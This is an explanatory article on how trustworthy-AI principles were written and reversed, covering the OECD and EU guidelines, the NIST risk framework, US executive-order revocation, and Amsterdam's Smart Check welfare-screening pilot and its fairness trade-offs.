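# Trustworthy-AI principles in national policy: how they were written and what happens when a government reverses course

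## What trustworthy-AI principles are and how governments adopt or cancel them

Trustworthy AI is a policy label for artificial intelligence that meets a list of qualities, usually including fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability. The label came into wide use around 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI principles and an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines. Governments have since written the same words into presidential orders, instructions to civil servants, technical standards, agreements with companies and statutes. Some of these texts have the force of law, while others are soft law, meaning principles, guidelines, standards and pledges that set expectations but are not directly enforced by any court or regulator.

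Governments have agreed on the terms used to describe trustworthy AI more easily than on what those terms mean. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two AI-ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept, "shaped by those with the power to define it". They also cite earlier work showing that policy documents and research papers on trustworthy AI emphasise different terms. A government can therefore keep the wording of a principle while changing what the principle requires.

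### Fairness, transparency and robustness in a benefits office

Amsterdam is an unusually well-documented example. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning system to screen welfare applications. Until then, a caseworker had read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check was to take over the first screening. It computed a risk score from 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

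Amsterdam expected to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city followed nearly every recommendation for ethical AI: it consulted experts, tested for bias and asked welfare recipients for their views.

Fairness is the requirement that an AI system not treat or affect people unjustly. To test it, someone has to choose a number. The investigative newsroom behind Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calculated four for the city's original model:

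| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged wrongly among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Share of the model's flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

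Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. This conflict follows from arithmetic, so better engineering would not remove it. The false positive rate equals the false positive share divided by the fraction of the group that needs no investigation. The figures imply that this fraction was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 28% and 37%. The fractions themselves are uncertain because they rest on the judgments of past investigators, who may have been harder on some groups than on others.

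Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that rate a measure of efficiency more than of harm. But there is a reasonable argument for equalising the false discovery rate, since if it differs between groups, the same risk score means different things for Dutch and foreign applicants. Some objections to Smart Check applied whichever measure the city chose. The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. The council argued that screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought that emotion and fear of another scandal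 had determined the council's view.

Transparency requires that people can learn that an AI system is in use, how it works or why it produced a result. A public notice meets the first requirement. The entry on Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register stated that the system used 15 data points, had learned from historical data and left a check to an employee. Amsterdam made the system's workings easier to understand by choosing an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions are easier to trace than those of most machine-learning models. The city also gave journalists the code. Data-protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Lighthouse Reports admits that this arrangement required some trust.

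An applicant may still not learn from any of this why the system selected her claim or how to contest it. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that users should also be able to understand why the same input yields a different output after an update, a requirement few principles spell out. They want developers to announce only the changes that matter for relying on the system, because announcing every change would overwhelm users with notices.

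Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly under unusual conditions, errors or attack. Computer scientists often test two parts of it separately, resistance to deliberate manipulation and performance on data unlike the training data. An applicant might manipulate a benefits screen by learning which answers lower the score, so publishing the code could make the system less robust. Smart Check's known problem was with unfamiliar data. More than half the cases in its training set were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers in ordinary practice flagged about 7%.

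After the first tests showed bias against migrants, the city gave some training cases more weight and others less, which closed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationals. Then it ran the system on live applications from June to August 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations mostly rose, and the share that found something hardly improved. A higher threshold could have cut the number of flags, but there was no such simple fix for the reversed bias, and the city shelved the pilot in November 2023. The model had passed the chosen fairness test on one set of applicants and failed it on the next, so a fairness result is of little use unless the model is also robust.

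### The forms a principle can take

The consequences for an official who ignores a principle depend on the kind of document that contains it. The table lists these kinds of document roughly from weakest to strongest legal force.

| Form | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments, often jointly | Nobody in law | Nobody; other governments may complain | The signatories abandon or rewrite it |
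| Voluntary standard | A standards body, or an agency such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Organisations that choose to follow it | Customers or auditors, if anyone | The issuing body revises or withdraws it |
| Company pledge | A company, usually after talks with a government | The company, as a matter of reputation | The public and the press; it carries no penalty of its own | The company drops it |
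| Executive order | The US president | Federal agencies | The president and White House staff | A new order, a statute or a court ruling |
| OMB memorandum | The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Federal agencies | OMB | A new memorandum |
| Regulation | An agency using power that Congress gave it | Companies and people, and the agency itself | The agency and the courts | A new rulemaking, a statute or a court ruling |
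| Statute | A legislature | Whomever the statute names | Regulators and courts | A new statute or a court ruling |

Legal force is not the same as reach. An executive order binds federal officials and usually touches private companies only indirectly, for example through the terms on which the government buys. Soft law can also harden. The European Union's AI Act took up the expert group's requirements and turned them into duties for high-risk systems, among them risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. (EU lawyers call the act a "regulation", but it is a statute in the sense of the table, since the EU's legislature adopted it and has to amend it.)

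Most executive orders begin as a draft by an official in an agency or the White House. Under a procedure President John F. Kennedy set in 1962, the draft goes to the Office of Management and Budget, then to the Justice Department for legal review, then to the office that publishes the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and finally to the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress, reports that a draft commonly goes through at least three rounds of agency comments and that presidents have skipped the procedure without legal consequence. An order has legal effect only if it rests on a power the president has from the Constitution or Congress. People outside the government can seldom enforce an order against it. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, ends with a clause stating that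 it gives no one an enforceable right.

Regulations take longer because, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency generally publishes a proposal, invites comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) distinguishes such rules from interpretive ones, which only explain how an agency reads a law. Interpretive rules have no legal force, and an agency can issue them without inviting public comment.

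Even a statute has to comply with higher law. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind an earlier welfare-fraud system, SyRI, was unlawful because it violated the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) considers the immediate effects limited, since the court confined itself to the circumstances of that case. But the court could invalidate the legislation, whereas Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise the city, which went ahead with Smart Check over the council's objection.

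### What revoking an executive order does

A president revokes an executive order by signing another that names it. This requires no particular reason and no consent from Congress or the courts, unless Congress has written the order's terms into a statute. An order that is not revoked stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office. Successive presidents sometimes reverse each other on the same policy. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice that workers need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

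When a president revokes an executive order, agencies no longer have to meet its remaining deadlines or start the projects it called for. What they have already done under it stands until someone cancels it, so presidents often add a second instruction to deal with that work. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which Donald Trump signed on his first day back in office, revoked 78 documents, including Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's main order on AI. It also directed two White House officials to review everything the government had done under those documents. Soon afterward, the law firm Wiley Rein told clients in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that the fate of OMB's AI guidance was uncertain and that two other Biden orders touching on AI were still in force. Three days after the revocation, Trump told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any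 action under the AI order that conflicted with his new policy, and gave OMB 60 days to revise two memoranda.

Memoranda and guidance that remain after an order is revoked are the easiest to remove, because the office that issued them can replace them. An office or institute that exists only because of the order loses its mandate when the order is revoked, but one that an agency head set up under the agency's own powers continues until the agency closes or reorganises it, or Congress stops funding it.

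When a president revokes an executive order, the clauses that agencies wrote into procurement rules and contracts under it do not automatically end, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums* (2025). Agencies have to amend the procurement rules, which has sometimes taken months or years, and the amendments mostly apply only to new contracts.

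An agency generally has to issue a new regulation to remove an old one. It has to explain why it changed its mind, address the factual findings that support the old rule and consider people who relied on it. For example, Trump signed an order in 2019 that restricted how agencies issue guidance, and agencies wrote regulations to carry it out. Biden revoked the order on his first day in 2021 and told agencies to rescind those regulations. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agencies are Rescinding Guidance Regulations at a Rapid Pace* tracked the rescissions. Government Executive's *Agencies Work to Roll Back Trump Directive Targeting ‘Unaccountable Bureaucrats’* (2021) reported that by April each agency was having to undo its rule through the same process it had used to make it.

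The procedure has exceptions, including rules about grants and cases where an agency has "good cause" to skip public comment. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) argues that the administration has applied them too broadly. In December 2025 the Justice Department deleted the parts of its civil-rights regulations that prohibited disparate impact, which is a practice's disproportionate harm to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The department took no comments before or after, reasoning that the rules concern conditions on federal funding, which the act exempts. The health department had voluntarily invited comment on such matters since 1971, but stopped in March 2025, saying that the practice cost money and slowed its response to new policy. In 2026 a federal district court struck down parts of a rule on immigration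 appeals because the government had wrongly claimed exceptions, and the government appealed.

Only Congress can repeal a federal statute, and the president can veto the repeal. Congress can protect an executive order by writing it into law, as it did with a series of sanctions on Russia. A president who wants to end those sanctions now has to follow the procedure in the statute.

### Five ways of reversing course

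Revocation, the formal cancelling of a text, is the easiest kind of reversal to see because it is dated and signed. It may still change less than the announcement suggests, for the reasons above.

When a government replaces a policy document, the new text often keeps much of the old one. In 1981, Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. Bill Clinton's 1993 replacement kept many basic features of Reagan's system but arguably eased its requirements. Readers have to compare such documents clause by clause to learn what a new president has changed.

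Redefining a principle keeps the word but changes its meaning. Amsterdam's model was biased against foreigners by one measure of fairness, but the same model would have been biased against the Dutch if the city had used the false discovery rate. A government similarly changes what counts as discrimination when it stops counting unequal effects and counts only unequal treatment. It can change a definition in a memorandum by issuing a new memorandum, but changing a definition in a regulation or statute requires rulemaking or legislation.

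Postponing a regulation means that its duties begin later. US courts generally treat the suspension of a published regulation as an amendment, so an agency is supposed to seek public comment first. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency delayed emission requirements for steel plants through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. The agency argued that the plants faced compliance problems that it had to resolve first. Opponents sued the same month. The agency issued a final rule in December, after taking comments, and in July 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot, without deciding whether the agency had been entitled to skip the comments.

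Non-enforcement leaves the text unchanged while officials stop acting on it. They may open no investigations, grant wide exemptions or leave posts empty. In his order of January 23, 2025, Trump told agencies to grant all the exemptions the law allowed from rules they could not yet rescind. Congress can produce the same result by withholding money. For years it used spending laws to bar funds for a legal unit that Franklin Roosevelt had provided for in a 1943 order. Non-enforcement is the hardest kind of reversal to date or prove because it may leave no document, so outsiders have to infer it from budgets, staffing and the number of cases an agency brings.

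## How the OECD principles and the EU expert guidelines were written

Much of the vocabulary that governments later adopted, replaced or redefined comes from two documents from spring 2019. On 8 April, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, and on 22 May, the OECD's governing council adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. Neither is legally binding. Governments adopted the OECD text themselves, whereas 52 individuals wrote the EU guidelines as advice that the Commission was free to ignore.

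### The OECD principles

In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group to work out principles that would help people trust and adopt AI. More than 50 people joined from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and technical bodies. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their final paper into a draft, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft in mid-March. The history printed with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives these dates but mentions no public consultation or disagreement, so outsiders know much less about the bargaining behind this text than about the EU's.

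The recommendation has five principles:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy among the values named
3. transparency and explainability
4. robustness, security and safety
5. accountability

A second part advises governments to invest in research, build up data and computing resources, adapt their regulation, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. The preamble's economic case for all this is that people adopt technology they trust, and that companies need a stable policy environment that preserves their incentives to innovate. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that adherents should do their best to carry out.

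AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first adherents as the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The United States was one of the 36, so the first Trump administration endorsed a list of values that included diversity, fairness and social justice. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text. Smuha (2019) points out in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that this brought in China and Russia, which had taken no part in the OECD's work.

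The OECD has since revised the recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the principles cover systems that generate text or images. In May 2024 it kept all five principles but added to them. AI actors, the OECD's term for those who build, deploy or operate AI, should now address misinformation that AI amplifies and guard against misuse. People should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD also spelled out what information people should receive about a system, and moved the passages on traceability and risk management from other principles to the accountability principle.

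### The EU guidelines from draft to final text

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. Several countries and many private bodies were already writing AI principles, and the Commission wanted one set for the whole European market, with practical steps. The 52 members it chose came from 28 countries and included academics, company staff, trade unionists and consumer advocates. They had six months to write a draft and three more to revise it, while also starting a second report about policy and investment. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, compares it with a Commission group on digital labour markets that also had nine months but only nine members.

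The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018 and invited comments for six weeks. More than 500 people and organisations responded, and representatives of the member states gave their views at a meeting in January.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Components of trustworthy AI | Ethical purpose, which included obeying the law; technical robustness | Lawful; ethical; robust, both technically and socially |
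| Principles | Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice, explicability | Respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, explicability |
| Requirements | Ten | Seven |
| Conflicts between principles | "No set way" to resolve them; an ethics expert should advise | A section on trade-offs; some rights are absolute |
| Scope | Trustworthy AI "made in Europe" | All AI applications in Europe |

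The group made the first change in response to a complaint that the draft mixed up law and ethics. A company might have concluded that its legal duties were as optional as the rest of the document, so the group asked a small legal task force to separate the two. The group also dropped beneficence, the duty to do good, as a separate principle. Smuha names beneficence as one of the most controversial points in the discussions.

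The group arrived at seven requirements mainly by pairing items from the draft's ten, such as robustness with safety and privacy with data governance. The seven are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Only societal and environmental well-being had no counterpart in the draft.

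Each requirement comes with questions for organisations that build or use AI, such as whether they have assessed a system's impact on fundamental rights. The members had hoped to try this assessment list on real cases before publishing it, but ran out of time. They persuaded the Commission to run a pilot instead, from June to December 2019, with a survey, interviews and an online forum. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group presented the final version, a voluntary self-assessment checklist known as ALTAI, in July 2020.

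### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, attacked the guidelines in a newspaper article as soon as they appeared. He wrote that he was not proud of the result, though he considered it the best text in the world on the subject. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted as *Expert commentary*. He also thought the idea of trustworthy AI was nonsense because only people can be trustworthy, and that robust technology would make an untrustworthy company more effective at behaving unethically.

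His main complaint was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Klöver and Fanta interviewed him and other members for *No red lines*. According to Metzinger, the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up a list of them. After several workshops they proposed to rule out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition and AI systems that people cannot recognise as such. Industry members then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. The final text contains neither that term nor the word "non-negotiable".

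Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company employees among the expert group's 52 members, or 26 industry representatives including those from lobbying associations. They also counted four experts in ethics and ten people from consumer and civil-rights organisations. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, thought industry dominated the group too much. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure that the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

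Smuha replies that the group's rules required consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the others. Any member could also have refused to sign and written a dissent, but none did, including Metzinger. This only partly answers Metzinger's complaint, which is about what the group left out. Under a consensus rule, a minority cannot add a sentence the others oppose, but it can block one they want. The signatures also do not show that members agreed on everything, since a note on the first page states that they do not necessarily agree with every statement.

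The drafts show that the group had begun to retreat from prohibitions before the public consultation. In December 2018 the section on these uses was already titled "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that members could not agree how serious the concerns were. The draft contained one flat prohibition, in its chapter on rights: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." But a few pages later the group objected to large-scale scoring mainly when it was disproportionate or had no legitimate purpose. It warned that autonomous weapons could start an arms race, but added that they could reduce collateral damage. Legal Futures' *Ethical impacts from AI “unimaginable”, says EU think tank* reported at the time that the final guidelines still contained warnings about autonomous weapons, tracking people and scoring them without their knowledge.

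In the new section on trade-offs, the group wrote that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger therefore went too far when he told Klöver and Fanta that no non-negotiable principles remained. But the guidelines do not list the systems that should not proceed, so a developer has to decide whether its own product is one of them.

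The group also removed the December draft's short section on long-term risks, including conscious AI and AI that improves itself beyond human control, though industry does not seem to have been behind this. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Only a footnote remained, recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. Smuha confirms that members argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting, and adds that they often did not divide by stakeholder group. The mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on text that the group left out. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) shares Metzinger's disappointment and suspicion of "ethical white-washing".

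Metzinger uses the term "ethics washing" to mean that companies keep a debate about ethics going to postpone or prevent laws. Smuha answers that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, that an expert group has no power to make law, and that many EU laws already applied to AI. She also points to the group's second report, published in June 2019, which recommended that the EU consider binding rules on traceability, auditing and prior oversight for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, had promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days, but in February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, which is a discussion document. Two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed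 to listen to its own experts.

The guidelines did not prevent regulation, since the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and based it partly on the seven requirements. It is less clear whether they delayed it. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late. The suspension delayed that discussion by some months, but a tight deadline is as plausible an explanation as a lobbying strategy.

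### Fairness, transparency and robustness in the two texts

The two documents resemble each other partly because several members of the EU group also sat on the OECD's group, as did the Commission. Smuha writes that the OECD took the concept of trustworthy AI from the EU group. The table sets the OECD's current wording beside the Commission's summary of the EU requirements.

| | OECD, as revised in 2024 | EU guidelines, 2019 | Open questions |
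|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | One of the values to respect, listed with non-discrimination, equality, diversity and social justice | Avoid "unfair bias"; make systems accessible to all, regardless of disability; involve stakeholders | Which differences between groups are unfair, and how to measure them |
| Transparency | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; explain the data and logic "where feasible and useful"; give people harmed by an output the means to challenge it | Make data, systems and business models transparent; suit explanations to the audience; tell people that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are | How detailed an explanation must be, and who decides what is feasible |
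| Robustness | Systems should work appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions, without "unreasonable" risks | Systems should be secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan | What error rate is acceptable, and which conditions to test |

The EU group knew that it had not defined fairness. *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (greentfrapp, 2019) quotes the group acknowledging "many different interpretations of fairness" and distinguishing a substantive side, which includes non-discrimination, from a procedural one. An official in Amsterdam could not have learned from either text which of the four measures to use for the city's welfare model, and could have cited both in support of any of them.

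Under the EU guidelines, people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive effect on their lives. Klöver and Fanta note that researchers were still looking for an acceptable way to provide one, and that making a system explainable can make it less accurate. The OECD avoided this difficulty by qualifying its transparency principle with the words "where feasible and useful".

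The OECD's version of robustness is narrower than that of the EU guidelines, which use the word in two senses. As part of one of the guidelines' seven requirements, robustness concerns accuracy and resistance to attack. As one of the three components of trustworthy AI, it covers the social setting as well as the technology.

Both documents leave much open, for defensible reasons. The OECD wanted a standard flexible enough to last as the technology changed quickly. The EU group pointed out in its draft that a system recommending songs does not raise the same problems as one recommending medical treatment, and a precise rule written for both would probably suit neither. Vagueness also made agreement easier. Smuha notes that even the word "bias" means different things to a computer scientist and an ethicist, and the EU group's 52 members had nine meetings to find a common language. China and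 the United States could hardly have endorsed the same principles in 2019 if the principles had specified which kinds of surveillance are compatible with human rights.

*How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens, 2024) explains this using political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an "empty signifier", a term whose meaning stays open so that groups with conflicting demands can unite behind it. An engineer can read "trustworthy" as robust, a lawyer as lawful and a philosopher as ethical, so all three can sign. The paper treats this as a political achievement, but argues that one partner's interpretation comes to dominate any such coalition, and that industry's interpretation dominated the EU guidelines.

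They base this on the text. The group took it for granted that Europe would use more AI and treated ethics as a way to limit the damage, like a "fire extinguisher". Its section on tensions covers conflicts between ethical principles but not conflicts between ethics and profit, such as the one between fairness and the wish to screen CVs cheaply when Amazon's recruitment software turned out to be biased against women. The questions in the assessment list make sense only to managers, who would be judging their own company's products. This last point is easy to confirm by reading the questions, but the broader claim about dominance is harder to establish from a published text, particularly if Smuha is right that the camps in the meetings were often mixed.

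### Counting the principles

By the end of 2019, there were so many sets of AI principles that scholars had begun reviewing them in bulk. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) summarises ten such reviews. In one of the best known, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019) searched systematically for non-binding documents on AI ethics and found 84 after removing duplicates. They sorted the contents under 11 principles and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues (2020) identified 47 principles in 36 prominent documents and grouped them into eight themes, including accountability, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, and safety and security. Other reviews covered between six and 200 documents, and most found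 fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability among the most common principles.

Reviewers had to decide which terms counted as the same principle, and they decided differently. Jobin and her colleagues used a category called non-maleficence, which overlaps with the safety and security category used by Fjeld's team. The review of 200 documents grouped trustworthiness with reliability, safety and security, although the EU group used the word for its entire list. None of the ten reviews has a main principle called robustness. One team chose its four principles before it began its review, so its result is not evidence of convergence.

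These counts also treat each document as independent, although many were based on earlier ones. Floridi and his co-authors condensed six earlier documents into five principles in 2018. The EU group, which included Floridi, adopted all five in its December draft, and the OECD then borrowed the group's concept of trustworthy AI.

A count of principles shows that two documents both call for fairness, but not whether they mean the same thing by it. One may mean equal error rates and the other equal treatment. Jobin and her colleagues themselves noted that the documents in their sample differed on how to interpret the principles, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, found the same with trustworthiness, which guidelines connect with anything from data security to sustainable development. Two of the later reviews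 that Papademas and colleagues summarise also found that the guidelines give organisations little help in putting the principles into practice.

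## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: a voluntary standard ordered by Congress

On January 26, 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. It is for any organisation that designs, buys or uses AI. The framework is soft law, like the OECD principles, from which NIST adapted its definition of an AI system. The OECD and the European Commission started their texts on their own initiative, but a statute required NIST to write the framework.

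### From the statute to the final text

In the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, Congress enacted the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required NIST's director to work to "develop, and periodically update" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. The director had two years from January 1, 2021, and had to collaborate with companies and other agencies, according to the text in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, a legal database. Another subsection, in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §278h–1*, requires NIST to support technical standards for testing AI training data and applications for bias.

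NIST first asked the public what the framework should aim for and how it should get there. According to Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST summarised the comments in October 2021 and published a concept paper that December, a first draft in March 2022 and a second that August. It also held three workshops. More than 240 organisations and individuals contributed, according to Rolling Thunder Security, a cybersecurity website. NIST posted the comments on its drafts online, so outsiders can follow this process more closely than the OECD's.

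The final text appeared 25 days after the two-year mark and nine months before Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110.

### The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

| Characteristic | What NIST means by it |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires and goes on doing so |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions |
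| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected changes, or degrades gracefully |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, which makes it possible to hold someone responsible |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means |
| Privacy-enhanced | Its design protects anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information |
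| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Those responsible for it address discrimination and harmful bias, including bias that nobody intended |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. Validating a system means confirming with objective evidence that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". A model that one city validated for its benefits office therefore needs new evidence before another city uses it on different applicants.

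Robustness comes under the same heading. NIST defines it as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including uses its designers did not foresee. A robust system should also minimise harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. NIST warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict. It deals with deliberate attacks mainly under security and resilience, so the OECD's single principle of robustness, security and safety corresponds to three of NIST's characteristics.

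The OECD also covers transparency and explainability in one principle, while NIST distinguishes three ideas. Transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. If Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model, had selected an applicant for investigation, transparency would let her learn that a model had scored her application, and from which data. An explanation would describe how the model combined those data into a score. An interpretation might tell her that her assets had pushed the score over the threshold, and that a high score was a reason to investigate, not a finding of fraud. NIST adds that a transparent system can still be inaccurate or unfair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is.

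On fairness, NIST is as open-ended as the EU's expert group. It writes that fairness "includes concerns for equality and equity" and is hard to define because perceptions differ among cultures and may change with the application. It is more specific about bias, which it divides into three kinds:

- Systemic bias lies in datasets, in an organisation's norms and practices, and in the wider society.
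- Computational and statistical bias consists of systematic errors, often because a sample does not represent the population.
- Human-cognitive bias affects how people read a system's output or fill in missing information.

A welfare model could have all three kinds of bias. Its training data might reflect an office's long habit of investigating foreigners more often than others, its sample might contain too many suspicious cases, and an investigator might take a high score as proof. NIST stresses that each kind can occur without "prejudice, partiality, or discriminatory intent", so an organisation cannot rule out bias by showing that it meant no harm. Reducing bias also does not guarantee that a system is fair. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced across groups but which people with disabilities cannot use.

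### One system through the four functions

The second half of the framework divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. These contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each describes a result, and the organisation chooses how to achieve it. NIST says that they are not a checklist and that users may select only some of them.

Govern concerns the whole organisation. The city's leaders would take responsibility for decisions about the model's risks, assign roles, decide how much risk to tolerate, keep an inventory of the city's AI systems, and set a procedure for retiring them. They would also need a way to collect and consider feedback from outside the development team. The Participation Council's objection to the whole experiment would have counted as such feedback, but the framework would not have given the council a veto.

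Mapping a system means describing its purpose, setting and likely effects. The team would record what a wrong flag could mean for an applicant. It would also look at similar systems, such as SyRI, an earlier system that had failed in court, and check whether the training data were representative. Smart Check's training data contained far too many suspicious cases, which a careful team might have recognized as a warning. At the end of this stage, the team would make an initial decision about whether to go ahead.

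Measure is the longest function, with 22 subcategories. The city would test the model in conditions like those it would run in, document the results for each characteristic and list the risks it could not measure. NIST also recommends comparing a system with the people it would assist or replace. For Smart Check, those were caseworkers, whose own suspicions had often proved unfounded. The city would have to evaluate fairness, but NIST offers no more help in choosing a measure than the OECD or EU texts do. It leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgment, observing that analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it.

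Under the framework's manage function, the city would act on the results. It could mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk, and it would compare the model with alternatives that do not use AI. Amsterdam mitigated a risk when it reweighted the training data and avoided one when it shelved the pilot. NIST writes that development and deployment should stop where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present. This is the closest the framework comes to the "red lines" that divided the EU's expert group, but it does not name any use of AI that is always unacceptable. It also "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation decides for itself what is too dangerous, and Amsterdam could have followed every step and still defended keeping the model.

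### Why the framework survived January 2025

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the framework stayed as it was. It was older than the order and had been required by an act of Congress, which a president cannot repeal.

The framework probably survived for political reasons too. Cancelling it would have done little for a government that wanted to free companies from burdens, because it imposed none. Some companies also liked it. Bhavin Shah, who founded the AI company Moveworks, told a House committee in June 2025 that NIST's standards were "actually pretty good" and that his firm followed many of the recommendations, News From The States reported. State legislators had also made the framework legally useful. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an anonymous online guide, lists Colorado and Texas among the states whose laws refer to it in safe harbours, which protect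 companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. Cancelling the framework would have created uncertainty for companies that relied on those safe harbours.

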